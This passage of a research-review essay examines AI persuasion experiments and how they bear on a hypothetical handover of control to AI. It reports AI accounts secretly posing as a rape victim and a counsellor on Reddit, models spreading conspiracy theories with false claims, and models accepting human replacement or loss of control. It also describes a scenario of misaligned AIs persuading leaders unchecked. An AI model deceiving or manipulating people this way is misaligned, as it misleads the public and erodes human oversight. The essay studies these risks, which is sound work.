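The two leans may also come from different stages of training. Enthusiasm for AI as an industry is common in the texts models learn from, while caution about AI agents may come from later safety training, though neither study tested this.

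A debate about a handover would involve both questions. An assistant might exaggerate how well AI runs a hospital and, in the same conversation, argue against giving it permanent authority over one, so the two studies can't show which way the overall effect would go. PowerBench is also an imperfect guide because its AI agents ask for power for themselves. In a handover, people would be offering to give up their own power, and none of the test's requests took that form. To the model, a request for a speech in favour of a handover would look like any other request for a speech.

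### Arguing better for one side

A model can also lean by arguing one side better than the other. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found such a difference in an experiment with 616 people in the UK. Participants rated whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded a short statement of their own views. The researchers assigned the model one position, the opposite position, or no position, and never told it to persuade anyone.

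| | Told to hold "not far enough" | Told to hold "too far" | Given no position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in opinion, compared with the control group | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 0.38 towards "too far" | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |
| Conversations in which the model offered new evidence | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| Conversations in which it addressed the person's own reasons | 85% | 52% | 74% |

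Without instructions, the model moved people towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. When it had to defend that view, it was about two and a half times as effective as when it had to defend the opposite one. This may be because, in the transcripts, it hedged more and changed the subject more often when it had to argue that feminism has gone too far. It also addressed the reasons of only 24 per cent of the people who disagreed with it when arguing that side, compared with 83 per cent when arguing the other.

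Participants did not notice the difference in quality. They rated the model about equally persuasive whichever position it held, perhaps because it was nearly always agreeable. Frantzi and colleagues found that flattery and accommodation made people feel the model was persuasive and on their side, but had no detectable link to how far their opinions moved.

The lean may come partly from the subject rather than the model. The researchers point out that coherent and widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer. Participants may also have felt some pressure to give a socially approved answer after a long conversation about equality, and ten minutes with a neutral human might have moved them the same way. The experiment used one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

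Still, the result suggests that giving both sides of a deliberation the same model may not make the contest equal. Suppose a model leaned against a handover as strongly as GPT-4o leaned on feminism. On a scale of support from 0 to 100, its case against a handover would lower listeners' support by 9.6 points, and its case for one would raise it by 3.8. If the effects added up, an audience that began at 40 and heard both cases would end at 34.2. If everyone then discussed the question with the same model as a supposedly neutral adviser, support would fall another 3.7 points, to 30.5.

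A model with the opposite lean would leave the same audience at 49.5. The organisers' choice of model would then make a difference of 19 points, more than AI's whole persuasive effect in the experiments with champion debaters. These figures rest on a crude assumption and a borrowed result. A campaign would also instruct its model much more forcefully than the researchers did, which might narrow the gap between the two cases. But that would not remove the lean of an adviser that nobody had instructed, and people would have trouble noticing that lean, as they did with the slanted writing assistants.

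### What models answer when asked about a handover

Whether current models have such a baseline view on succession is uncertain, because few people have asked them systematically. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) is the most direct attempt, an exploratory evaluation that took about two weeks and was designed to cost less than $20 to run. It tested several models with questions about digital minds, human control and the long-term future, and their answers were fairly similar. The models mostly accepted futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, in some cases even without the humans' consent. They also accepted people giving up decisions to AI if the gain in welfare was large enough.

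The models' acceptance had limits. They generally rejected bargains with rogue AIs and preferred several centres of power to domination by a single actor. They differed on how much welfare would justify the loss of control, and more sharply on human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out from the others.

Informal polls have produced the opposite answer. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, a poll on an AI vendor's website, six models voted on whether humanity should surrender its autonomy and cede authority immediately, and all six voted no. In another poll on the site, Opper had four models discuss AI taking over, and all four rejected it.

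The wording could account for much of the disagreement. Gundlach's questions described large benefits in return for control, while the poll described an immediate surrender and mentioned no benefits. The models' reasons also do not rule out every handover. GPT-5.4 objected that an instant transfer would lack consent, accountability and due process, but was open to AI helping through limited, democratically approved arrangements. A handover that followed years of debate and a referendum would meet at least the objection about consent. In the other poll, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 argued that AI lacks the moral reasoning needed to govern, which supporters of a handover could accept as a reason to wait for better systems.

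Some models decline to take a position. When IBTimes UK asked models whether they would sign a public statement on superintelligence if they were academic researchers, Gemini replied that an AI model can't take a personal stance, then set out the arguments on both sides. The voice experiment showed that a model without an assigned position can shift people's opinions, so an answer that looks neutral, like Gemini's, may still influence people.

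In a much larger survey on a related question, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The models' median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, their median was 5 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of them answered between 0 and 70 per cent. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88 per cent of their answers.

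An assembly whose members consulted ten different assistants might therefore hear almost the same number ten times and mistake it for a consensus among experts. Kauk thinks the figure probably reflects what people have written, including published surveys of researchers, rather than an independent judgment. It is also weak evidence of the models' attitude to a handover, because the question doesn't distinguish between AI taking control by force and people giving it away, and a model could count the peaceful case as a disaster or not.

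### How stable the answers are

Nobody has yet shown that models' answers on succession stay consistent when the question is reworded. Gundlach lists robustness as future work, and Kauk used a single prompt in English. Kauk did ask each model the same question five times, and individual answers varied a good deal between runs, though nearly always within a narrow range.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models two questionnaires about their views on human nature, authority, the purpose of life and similar subjects. The answers changed little when the questionnaires were repeated, but more when the instructions changed. Telling a model that it was a tax accountant moved it towards accepting hierarchical authority, and a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care shifted more than half of the positions in the longer questionnaire.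 Conversations between two copies of a model also shifted its answers.

None of these questions were about succession. But if hidden instructions from whoever runs an assistant also partly determine its answers on that subject, a poll of models with no instructions would be a poor guide to what deliberators would hear from a company's app.

Training affects the answers too. Developers train models to support human oversight, and Mills reports that Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine it. A model that opposes a handover may therefore be repeating its developer's policy, which is a reason to give its opposition little weight as evidence. Safety training also reduced how much consciousness three open models attributed to themselves and to other beings, according to Lopez-Sola and colleagues' summary of *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*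 (2026). People disagree about whether AI systems have interests of their own. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), Suleyman denies that they have feelings or innate preferences, while the Anthropic document he criticises calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain.

### An experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI systems can change people's minds about AI rights, AI consciousness or human control of the future. The persuasion studies used subjects such as immigration, the monarchy and conspiracy theories, and the studies of models' views on AI did not measure their effect on people. A model's stated opinion is weak evidence of that effect, because a model whose answers oppose a handover might still produce very good arguments for one, and a balanced answer might still change people's views.

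The voice experiment's design would suit this question. Researchers could have several models argue for a handover, argue against it, or discuss it with no assigned position, and measure people's views before and after. The conversations with no assigned position would be the most informative, because that is how most people would use an assistant. Researchers would need to compare them with conversations about the same question with a neutral human. They would also need at least two descriptions of the proposal, one stressing its benefits and one stressing its permanence, since the models' own answers seem to depend on which of these the question mentions.

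## The Reddit experiment and the search for effects outside the laboratory

Paid study participants have a financial reason to keep reading, unlike voters and forum users. Researchers have also tried to measure how much AI persuades people in more natural conditions, and one team did so without telling the people it studied.

### A covert test on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" (∆) to a commenter who changes or seriously challenges their view. A team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the project ran for four months, from November 2024 to March 2025.

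A language model wrote every comment, and the researchers checked each one for harmful content. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes their explanation that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the team also collected personal details from users' posting histories so the model could tailor its replies. According to Administrata's *researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized ai persuasion experiment on reddit users*, Reddit's spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts (hid their posts from other users without telling the account holders).

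The Decoder counts 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta for every 13 comments. Linch, who reviewed the evidence on AI persuasion for Forethought in October 2026, puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's real users. The accounts used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already tested on similar arguments without involving anyone on the forum. Contractors rated its replies against human ones, and their ratings put it at about the 78th percentile.

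The AI used some of the accounts to pose as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had finished, and announced it in April 2025. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first refused to block publication, because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that the team would not publish its results. Only a preliminary write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), has circulated. It begins with a warning that malicious actors could use AI to produce deceptive content on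 an unprecedented scale.

### What 137 deltas can show

The posters didn't know they were in an experiment and weren't paid, yet they credited AI comments with changing or shaking their views 137 times. So AI can persuade people who aren't paid to read its arguments.

The experiment doesn't show that the AI argued better than people do. The AI claimed false identities, such as being a trauma counsellor, which honest commenters can't do, so its 98th-percentile result reflects both the quality of its arguments and the benefit of lying about who was making them. The lying may partly explain why GPT-4o did so much better on the live forum than in OpenAI's test, though tailoring may also have helped, and contractors who rate arguments are a different audience from people defending their own opinions. The comparison with real users is also uneven, because they pick the threads that interest them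 and some no doubt comment in passing, whereas the AI accounts existed only to change minds.

A delta is also a generous measure of persuasion, because posters can award one to a comment that only challenged their view, and it reflects only what they thought that day. r/ChangeMyView is closer to ordinary life than a paid study, but its posters have asked for counterarguments, which makes them more receptive than most people who meet an opposing opinion online.

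Linch considers the experiment unethical, but thinks its dishonesty makes it more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. Linch was most struck by how easily the accounts lied. In a debate on succession, such an account could pose as a nurse who had seen an AI catch an error that three doctors missed, or as a father whose child had died because of an AI's mistake. Readers can't check an anonymous stranger's life the way they can look up a statistic. Such lies are manipulation by the definition used here, whichever side they help.

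Honest participants may also be harmed. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Without that trust, a real nurse with a relevant story would have trouble getting anyone to believe it.

### Conversations with voters in three countries

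Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied real elections, but their participants were recruited and knew that an AI would try to persuade them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* covers the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with an AI. In the national elections, the AI argued for one of the two leading candidates.

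In all three countries, the conversations moved voters towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Tadepalli describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political ads. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. As in the experiments on British policies, the chatbots persuaded people mostly with relevant facts and evidence. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, whose commentary Nature Asia (2025) quotes, warn that the models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful, because they have better information on some topics than on others.

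Conversation alone probably can't explain such a large lead over advertising. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was only 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Attention may explain much of the rest. Participants in the election study read several rounds of argument about a candidate, while a viewer gives an ad perhaps half a minute and may be looking at a phone.

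An ad, however, doesn't need anyone's permission. Suppose an ad moves the people who see it by 1 point and reaches 60 voters in every 100, while a conversation moves people by 5 points but only two in every 100 agree to have one. The ad shifts the average voter by 0.6 points and the conversation by 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the sceptics' case rests largely on this kind of arithmetic:

average shift = share of people reached × shift among those reached × share of the shift left on voting day

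Laboratory experiments measure the middle term. Sceptics think the other two are small in real life.

### The sceptics' case

Sam Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhumanly persuasive well before it had superhuman general intelligence. In October 2026, Linch's best guess was that AI persuasion, broadly construed, was somewhere between the level of the median human and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. The two higher levels are the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion, and persuaders better than any human.

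For Linch, persuasion "broadly construed" includes not just argument but building relationships, capturing attention, persuading whole populations and even inventing ideologies and religions. An AI could therefore beat a world champion debater in a chat window and still be a mediocre persuader overall. Linch accepts that experiments may not bring out everything the newest models can do, but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world. Linch also isn't much impressed by the donation experiment in which AI beat professional canvassers, because people were giving away fractions of a pound.

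Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks the experiments have measured the easy part of persuasion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he argues that it is harder to get people's attention, and harder still to shift a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving of roughly a quarter to a half is modest given that AI writes arguments for almost nothing, presumably because most of the money still goes on getting people to read them.

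Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI, according to a feature in the journal *Science* as summarised by Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology site.

Tadepalli looked for effects outside the laboratory and found none. Campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this and lost badly. Polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He argues that if AI ads had been changing minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

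Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes agents that can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them. He calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that his campaign was listening. In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied. Even if every reply had led to a conversation that shifted the voter by 12.9 points, as in the UK policy experiments, and everyone had voted immediately afterwards, the average shift among targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points (0.017 × 12.9).

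Foreign propaganda has done no better. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli concludes that experiments test persuasion in "easy mode". Participants volunteer for long conversations full of information, treat the AI as trustworthy by default, and probably don't hold their views very strongly if they are willing to take part.

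This evidence varies in strength. The polling argument is weak, because parties lose and polls miss by four points for many reasons other than advertising, and Republicans might have done worse without the ads. Most of the money also went on one-way messages, which the conversation experiments didn't test. Influence operations that OpenAI catches may be clumsier than the ones it misses, and its first report dates from 2024, so those operators had weaker models. The response rate for texting is better evidence, because it directly measures whether strangers will engage with AI, a step the experiments skip. They seldom do, but the response rate doesn't show how AI affects those who do.

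### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

One way around the shortage of attention is to persuade people who are already talking to an AI about something else. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people. Kalla randomly gave each of them one of three things:

- a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing its purpose
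- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier example, those effects are about 0.9 and 9 points. On a question with only two answers, they were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla infers that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

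This is better evidence for the sceptics than anything from the midterms, because it comes from a randomised experiment in which people used the chatbot for their own purposes. The open conversation had a large effect, which rules out the possibility that these people were just hard to persuade. The result also counts against the fear that an assistant with a hidden bias will gradually win its users over.

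The result's implications for succession depend on why the effect was so small. People may have hardly ever discussed economic policy with their chatbot, giving the AI few chances to argue, or they may have discussed it often without being swayed by the subtle arguments. Only the second explanation would be reassuring about a deliberation about succession, where participants would discuss the subject all day.

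The slanted writing assistants are a reason to take the first explanation seriously. Their purpose was also hidden, yet they noticeably shifted the opinions of people writing about the issue within minutes. If contact with the subject explains the difference, an assembly member who asks an assistant forty questions about a handover is at greater risk of being swayed than someone who asks it for recipes and occasionally mentions the news. However, researchers measured the writing assistants' effects only in the short term.

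### Three settings for a decision on succession

The sceptics' reasons apply unequally to the ways in which people might decide on a handover.

| | Citizens' assembly | Years of public argument | Small group that uses AI daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI get a hearing? | Yes, for hours or days | Rarely, unless people ask it | Yes, because members ask it |
| Time for effects to fade before the decision | Little | Months or years | Little, since contact continues |
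| Who answers the AI? | Speakers for the other side | Anyone, but unevenly | Colleagues and staff, who may use the same AI |
| Closest evidence | Experiments with paid participants | The midterms and Kalla's stealth chatbot | No direct evidence |

The members of a citizens' assembly, like those of a deliberative poll, have agreed to listen for hours, so reaching them is not a problem. If they vote at the end of the final session, the persuasive effect has little time to fade. Tadepalli's description of easy mode fits an assembly well, and members may trust an AI witness more because the organisers invited it.

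Simon's point that existing views are hard to shift applies less to this subject, since few people have held a view on handing control to AI for long. Linch's complaint about low stakes is more relevant. Participants lose almost nothing by moving a slider or giving away a few pence, whereas an assembly member voting on an irreversible handover has good reason to be careful. That caution might reduce the persuasive effect, but nobody has measured by how much. Members would also hear from opponents, which most of the experiments didn't allow. So the laboratory results are a reasonable first estimate for an assembly in which only one side has a capable AI, but are probably too high for one in which both sides do.

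A public argument about succession that lasts for years looks much more like the conditions the sceptics describe. Most people will ignore messages about succession, as they ignored the campaign texts, and most of a conversation's effect will have faded long before a referendum.

Repetition could offset some of the fading. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each adds 10 points, and 40 per cent of any shift survives each month, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o. After many months, the total just after each conversation levels off at

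10 + 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

On these assumptions, years of monthly persuasion have less than twice the effect of one conversation. The limit would be higher if fading slows after the first month, as the follow-up with champion debaters suggests, and lower if people tire of hearing the same case. Either way, the calculation assumes that someone comes back every month for an argument about AI control, when few people came even once to talk about an election.

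But people who would never reply to a campaign's chatbot may ask their own assistant what to think about a handover once it is in the news, so the assistant would reach them without a campaign. Huxiu makes a similar point about AI becoming a single entrance to search, shopping and political information, which could give its owner a great deal of power even if each exchange had only a small effect. Kalla's result suggests that a hidden bias would do little as long as users seldom raise the subject. If half the country were asking about it in the month before a referendum, the experiments with open conversations might be a better guide to the bias's effect.

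A campaign also does not have to reach everybody. In a public argument that lasts years, journalists, researchers and legislators' staff write what others read. In the autumn of 2026, much of the debate on handover took place among people who already worked with AI every day.

A small group, such as a cabinet, a company board or the leaders of a few AI laboratories, might decide the question of AI succession, or decide enough smaller questions to leave little for anyone else to settle. If its members use AI all day, the sceptics' arguments that persuasive messages struggle to get attention and that their effects fade hardly apply, because the members seek the AI's advice themselves and return to it before any shift in their views has had time to wear off.

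Average effects are also a poor guide to small groups. Imagine a council of nine that opposes a handover by five votes to four, so that one opponent who changes sides reverses the result. If Kalla's figures applied, each opponent would have about a 1 per cent chance of switching after eight weeks with a stealthy chatbot and a 21 per cent chance after one open conversation. Assuming that they switched independently of one another, the chance of losing at least one of the five would be

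1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5 per cent after stealth persuasion

1 − 0.79⁵ ≈ 69 per cent after an open conversation

Officials who know the subject well may be harder to persuade than people in a study, so neither figure is a forecast. But council members advise one another and often defer to the same colleague, so they wouldn't switch independently. An AI that persuaded that colleague could win several votes at once.

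*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a more extreme version, in which AI systems influence a leader's allies, constituents and social media as well as the leader. A leader who doubted the AI's advice would then turn to people who had heard the same thing from the same source. Consulting a second AI would help only if it could catch the first one's errors, and it may not be able to. This scenario assumes that the systems are capable, that they share an aim and that nobody is checking them. Politicians have always relied on advisers who exaggerate the importance of their own field, and democracies have coped, partly because rival advisers could expose the exaggeration. That protection weakens if the decisions become too complicated for anyone involved to follow.

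An AI might be able to persuade the group without misleading it. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. He compares this to a market maker, who earns money by offering to buy and sell shares while leaving the traders on both sides better off. An AI could be far better than any human at finding bargains that benefit both the person it is persuading and itself, or whoever deploys it. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a minimum for how persuasive AI could become, and expects that minimum to be well above human level.

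Among a small group, such bargains could add up to a handover that no one had argued for. A finance minister might let an AI set budgets because its forecasts are better, and a defence minister might let it manage supplies because it wastes less. Each would be right about the benefit to their own department, but people could no longer easily take back control. That loss would fall mostly on the public, who had no part in the bargains.

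## Does AI influence lead people to better judgments?

Someone who changes their mind after talking to an AI may have learned something. If AI systems moved people towards what they would conclude after careful thought, the systems' persuasive advantage might do little harm to deliberation about succession, and might even improve it. When a question has a known answer, researchers can test this by checking whether AI leads people to it. On policy questions, they can compare the views of people who talked to an AI with those of people who studied and discussed the same question at length.

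### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

The second test needs a record of what people think after careful discussion, and deliberative polls provide one. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of the public before and after they study balanced material, discuss it in small groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls.

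*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four American polls from 2019 to 2023 as a standard for judging AI's influence. The researchers took 65 proposals from the polls, 29 on taxes, benefits, energy and elections, and 36 on chatbots, including how human-like they should be. They then recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, the control group, talked to it about travel.

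In the policy conversations, the models' only instruction was to keep their name and maker secret. They were not told to persuade anyone, so the experiment tests AI as an ordinary adviser rather than as an advocate. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44 per cent of people said afterwards that their views had changed.

To compare the two kinds of influence, the researchers calculated two numbers for each proposal, both on a scale from 0 to 10:

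change in the poll = average support after deliberating − average support before

change with AI = average support after the conversation − average support before

The researchers looked across all the proposals to see whether those that gained support after deliberation in the polls also tended to gain it after conversations with AI. As an invented example, suppose deliberation raised support for new nuclear plants from 6.0 to 7.0 and lowered support for monthly cash grants from 4.5 to 3.9. If conversations with AI raised the first by 0.4 and lowered the second by 0.2, AI would have moved opinion in the same direction as deliberation on both, though less far.

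They did. If there were no real link, chance would produce one at least this strong about one time in 50 for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and one time in 100 for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group also used a chatbot and answered the same questions twice, but its opinions showed no such pattern, so neither of those can explain the link.

P-values don't measure the strength of a link, but these correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4 if the proposals are treated as independent. The polls would then account for a little under a fifth of the variation in how AI moved opinion across proposals. The true correlation may be stronger, because random error in both sets of averages weakens the measured one. Still, with a correlation of 0.4, AI and deliberation could have moved people in opposite directions on many proposals.

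The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but hardly changed (+0.03) after conversations with AI. Opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out after people talked to AI, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, which a political opponent is less likely to do in person, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, assembly members who consulted assistants in private instead of meeting their opponents could end up with a similar average view but remain just as divided.

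The six models had very similar effects, even though people rated some as much more enjoyable and accurate than others. This is mildly reassuring for organisers who have to choose a model, though a second model might make the same mistakes as the first.

A match with deliberative polls is weaker evidence of good judgment than it may appear. People could have moved in the same direction for worse reasons. The models may also have learned from the polls' published results, and could have passed on the conclusions without the thinking behind them. The comparison also assumes that deliberation improves people's views. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the briefing material and that nobody can do so with complete neutrality. An AI might also be right where a poll went wrong. They therefore don't recommend training models to match the polls. They suggest investigating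 large differences one by one, especially any that benefit the model's maker.

The proposals in *DeliberationBench* that come closest to succession are those about chatbots, because the models were discussing rules for systems like themselves. They include whether chatbots should limit themselves to friendship rather than romance, and whether they should draw on a user's past conversations without saying so. People moved in the same general direction as the poll here too. But none of these proposals would give AI power over anyone, and people could reverse any of them later.

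### Right and wrong answers in a paid quiz

The quiz experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet out-persuaded paid humans applies the other test, because most of its questions had known answers. Each person answered ten two-option questions drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts. For each question, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned the persuader to steer the person towards the right or wrong answer. The most accurate people won £10 bonuses, and everyone knew their partner's suggestions might be unhelpful.

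| Persuader | Direction | Followed the persuader | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not applicable | 70.2% |
| Human | Right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| Claude | Right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Human | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% |

(The last two columns don't match exactly because nobody yet knew the outcome of the forecasts. On those questions, "right" meant arguing that a recent trend would continue, which proved correct for 14 of the 18 forecasts.)

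Claude was better than the human persuaders both at helping people and at misleading them. It raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it steered people toward correct answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it steered them toward wrong ones, while the humans changed it by 7.8 either way. In terms of odds, Claude's two effects were nearly equal. People without a persuader had odds of about 2.4 to 1 of answering correctly. Claude roughly doubled those odds to 4.7 to 1 when it helped, and halved them to 1.2 to 1 when it misled. The fall in percentage points was larger than the rise because people who already get 70 per cent right have less room to improve than to get worse.

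Whether such a persuader improves people's judgment on balance therefore depends on how often it argues for the truth. If it does so for a share q of questions, the gains and losses cancel out when

q × 12.2 = (1 − q) × 15.1

which gives a q of about 0.55. By this estimate, people would do better with Claude than alone if it steered them right more than 55 per cent of the time, and at 80 per cent they would gain nearly seven points. The calculation assumes that people would trust a more reliable persuader no more than they trusted this one, so it probably understates the benefit of a good adviser.

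The balance between helping and misleading people was worse in a follow-up with DeepSeek v3. The model raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for incorrect ones. It outperformed the human persuaders only at misleading people.

Over the ten questions, people became less likely to follow Claude's wrong suggestions but followed its right ones as readily as before. Those who had resisted a wrong suggestion were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. But most people could answer most of the questions without help, so they had a reasonable chance of noticing Claude's errors.

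### Conspiracy theories, debunked and promoted

The quiz questions were trivial, and nobody's worldview depended on them. Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since many psychologists had thought that people hold on to them for emotional reasons and can't be persuaded by evidence. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. GPT-4 Turbo talked with each person in the treatment group for about eight minutes, answering the evidence they gave for their theory. The control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

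On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed it with the AI than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27 per cent of those who discussed their theory no longer leaned towards believing it, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The researchers found no significant fading after two months, whereas only about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on British political opinions remained after one month. According to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false.

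In June 2026 *Science*, which published the study, attached an expression of concern to it, a warning journals use while they look into a problem. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had not applied the rules for excluding participants as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent the journal a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating that analysis when it issued the notice, so the exact figures above remain provisional.

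The main finding looks secure, because other experiments support it. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a Dutch and German team, found a similar effect for theories about health. It concludes that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI, rather than because of it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method also works when people think the AI is a human. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended it to theories about events that are still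 developing.

In these studies the AI argued only against conspiracy theories, so they do not show whether AI persuades people best when it has the truth on its side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. A separate check found that about nine in ten of these theories were false. The researchers allowed the models to lie, except where noted in the table.

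| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o spread false beliefs about as effectively as it corrected them, and its standard safeguards made almost no difference. The newer models varied, but all three in the table had large effects in both directions. In the two experiments that allowed GPT-4o to lie, people rated it as equally unbiased whether it had argued for the false belief or against it.

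GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued for the theory in only 21 per cent of the conversations in which the researchers had told it to. It more often argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims in those conversations were false, compared with 41 per cent for Claude, 82 per cent for Grok and 89 per cent for Gemini. A capable model can therefore argue for the truth even when a user asks it not to, but the other models' results show that developers can't count on this happening by itself.

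Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about 60 per cent less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left its ability to debunk them almost unchanged. In 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was meant to promote a theory, it did not, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than the version that was free to make false claims.

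It still persuaded some people, because true statements can mislead. An advocate can pick out suspicious facts, leave out context and place unrelated events side by side. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the versions of GPT-4o that could lie still raised belief by about 11 points, even though a fact-checker examining each claim separately would have found little wrong.

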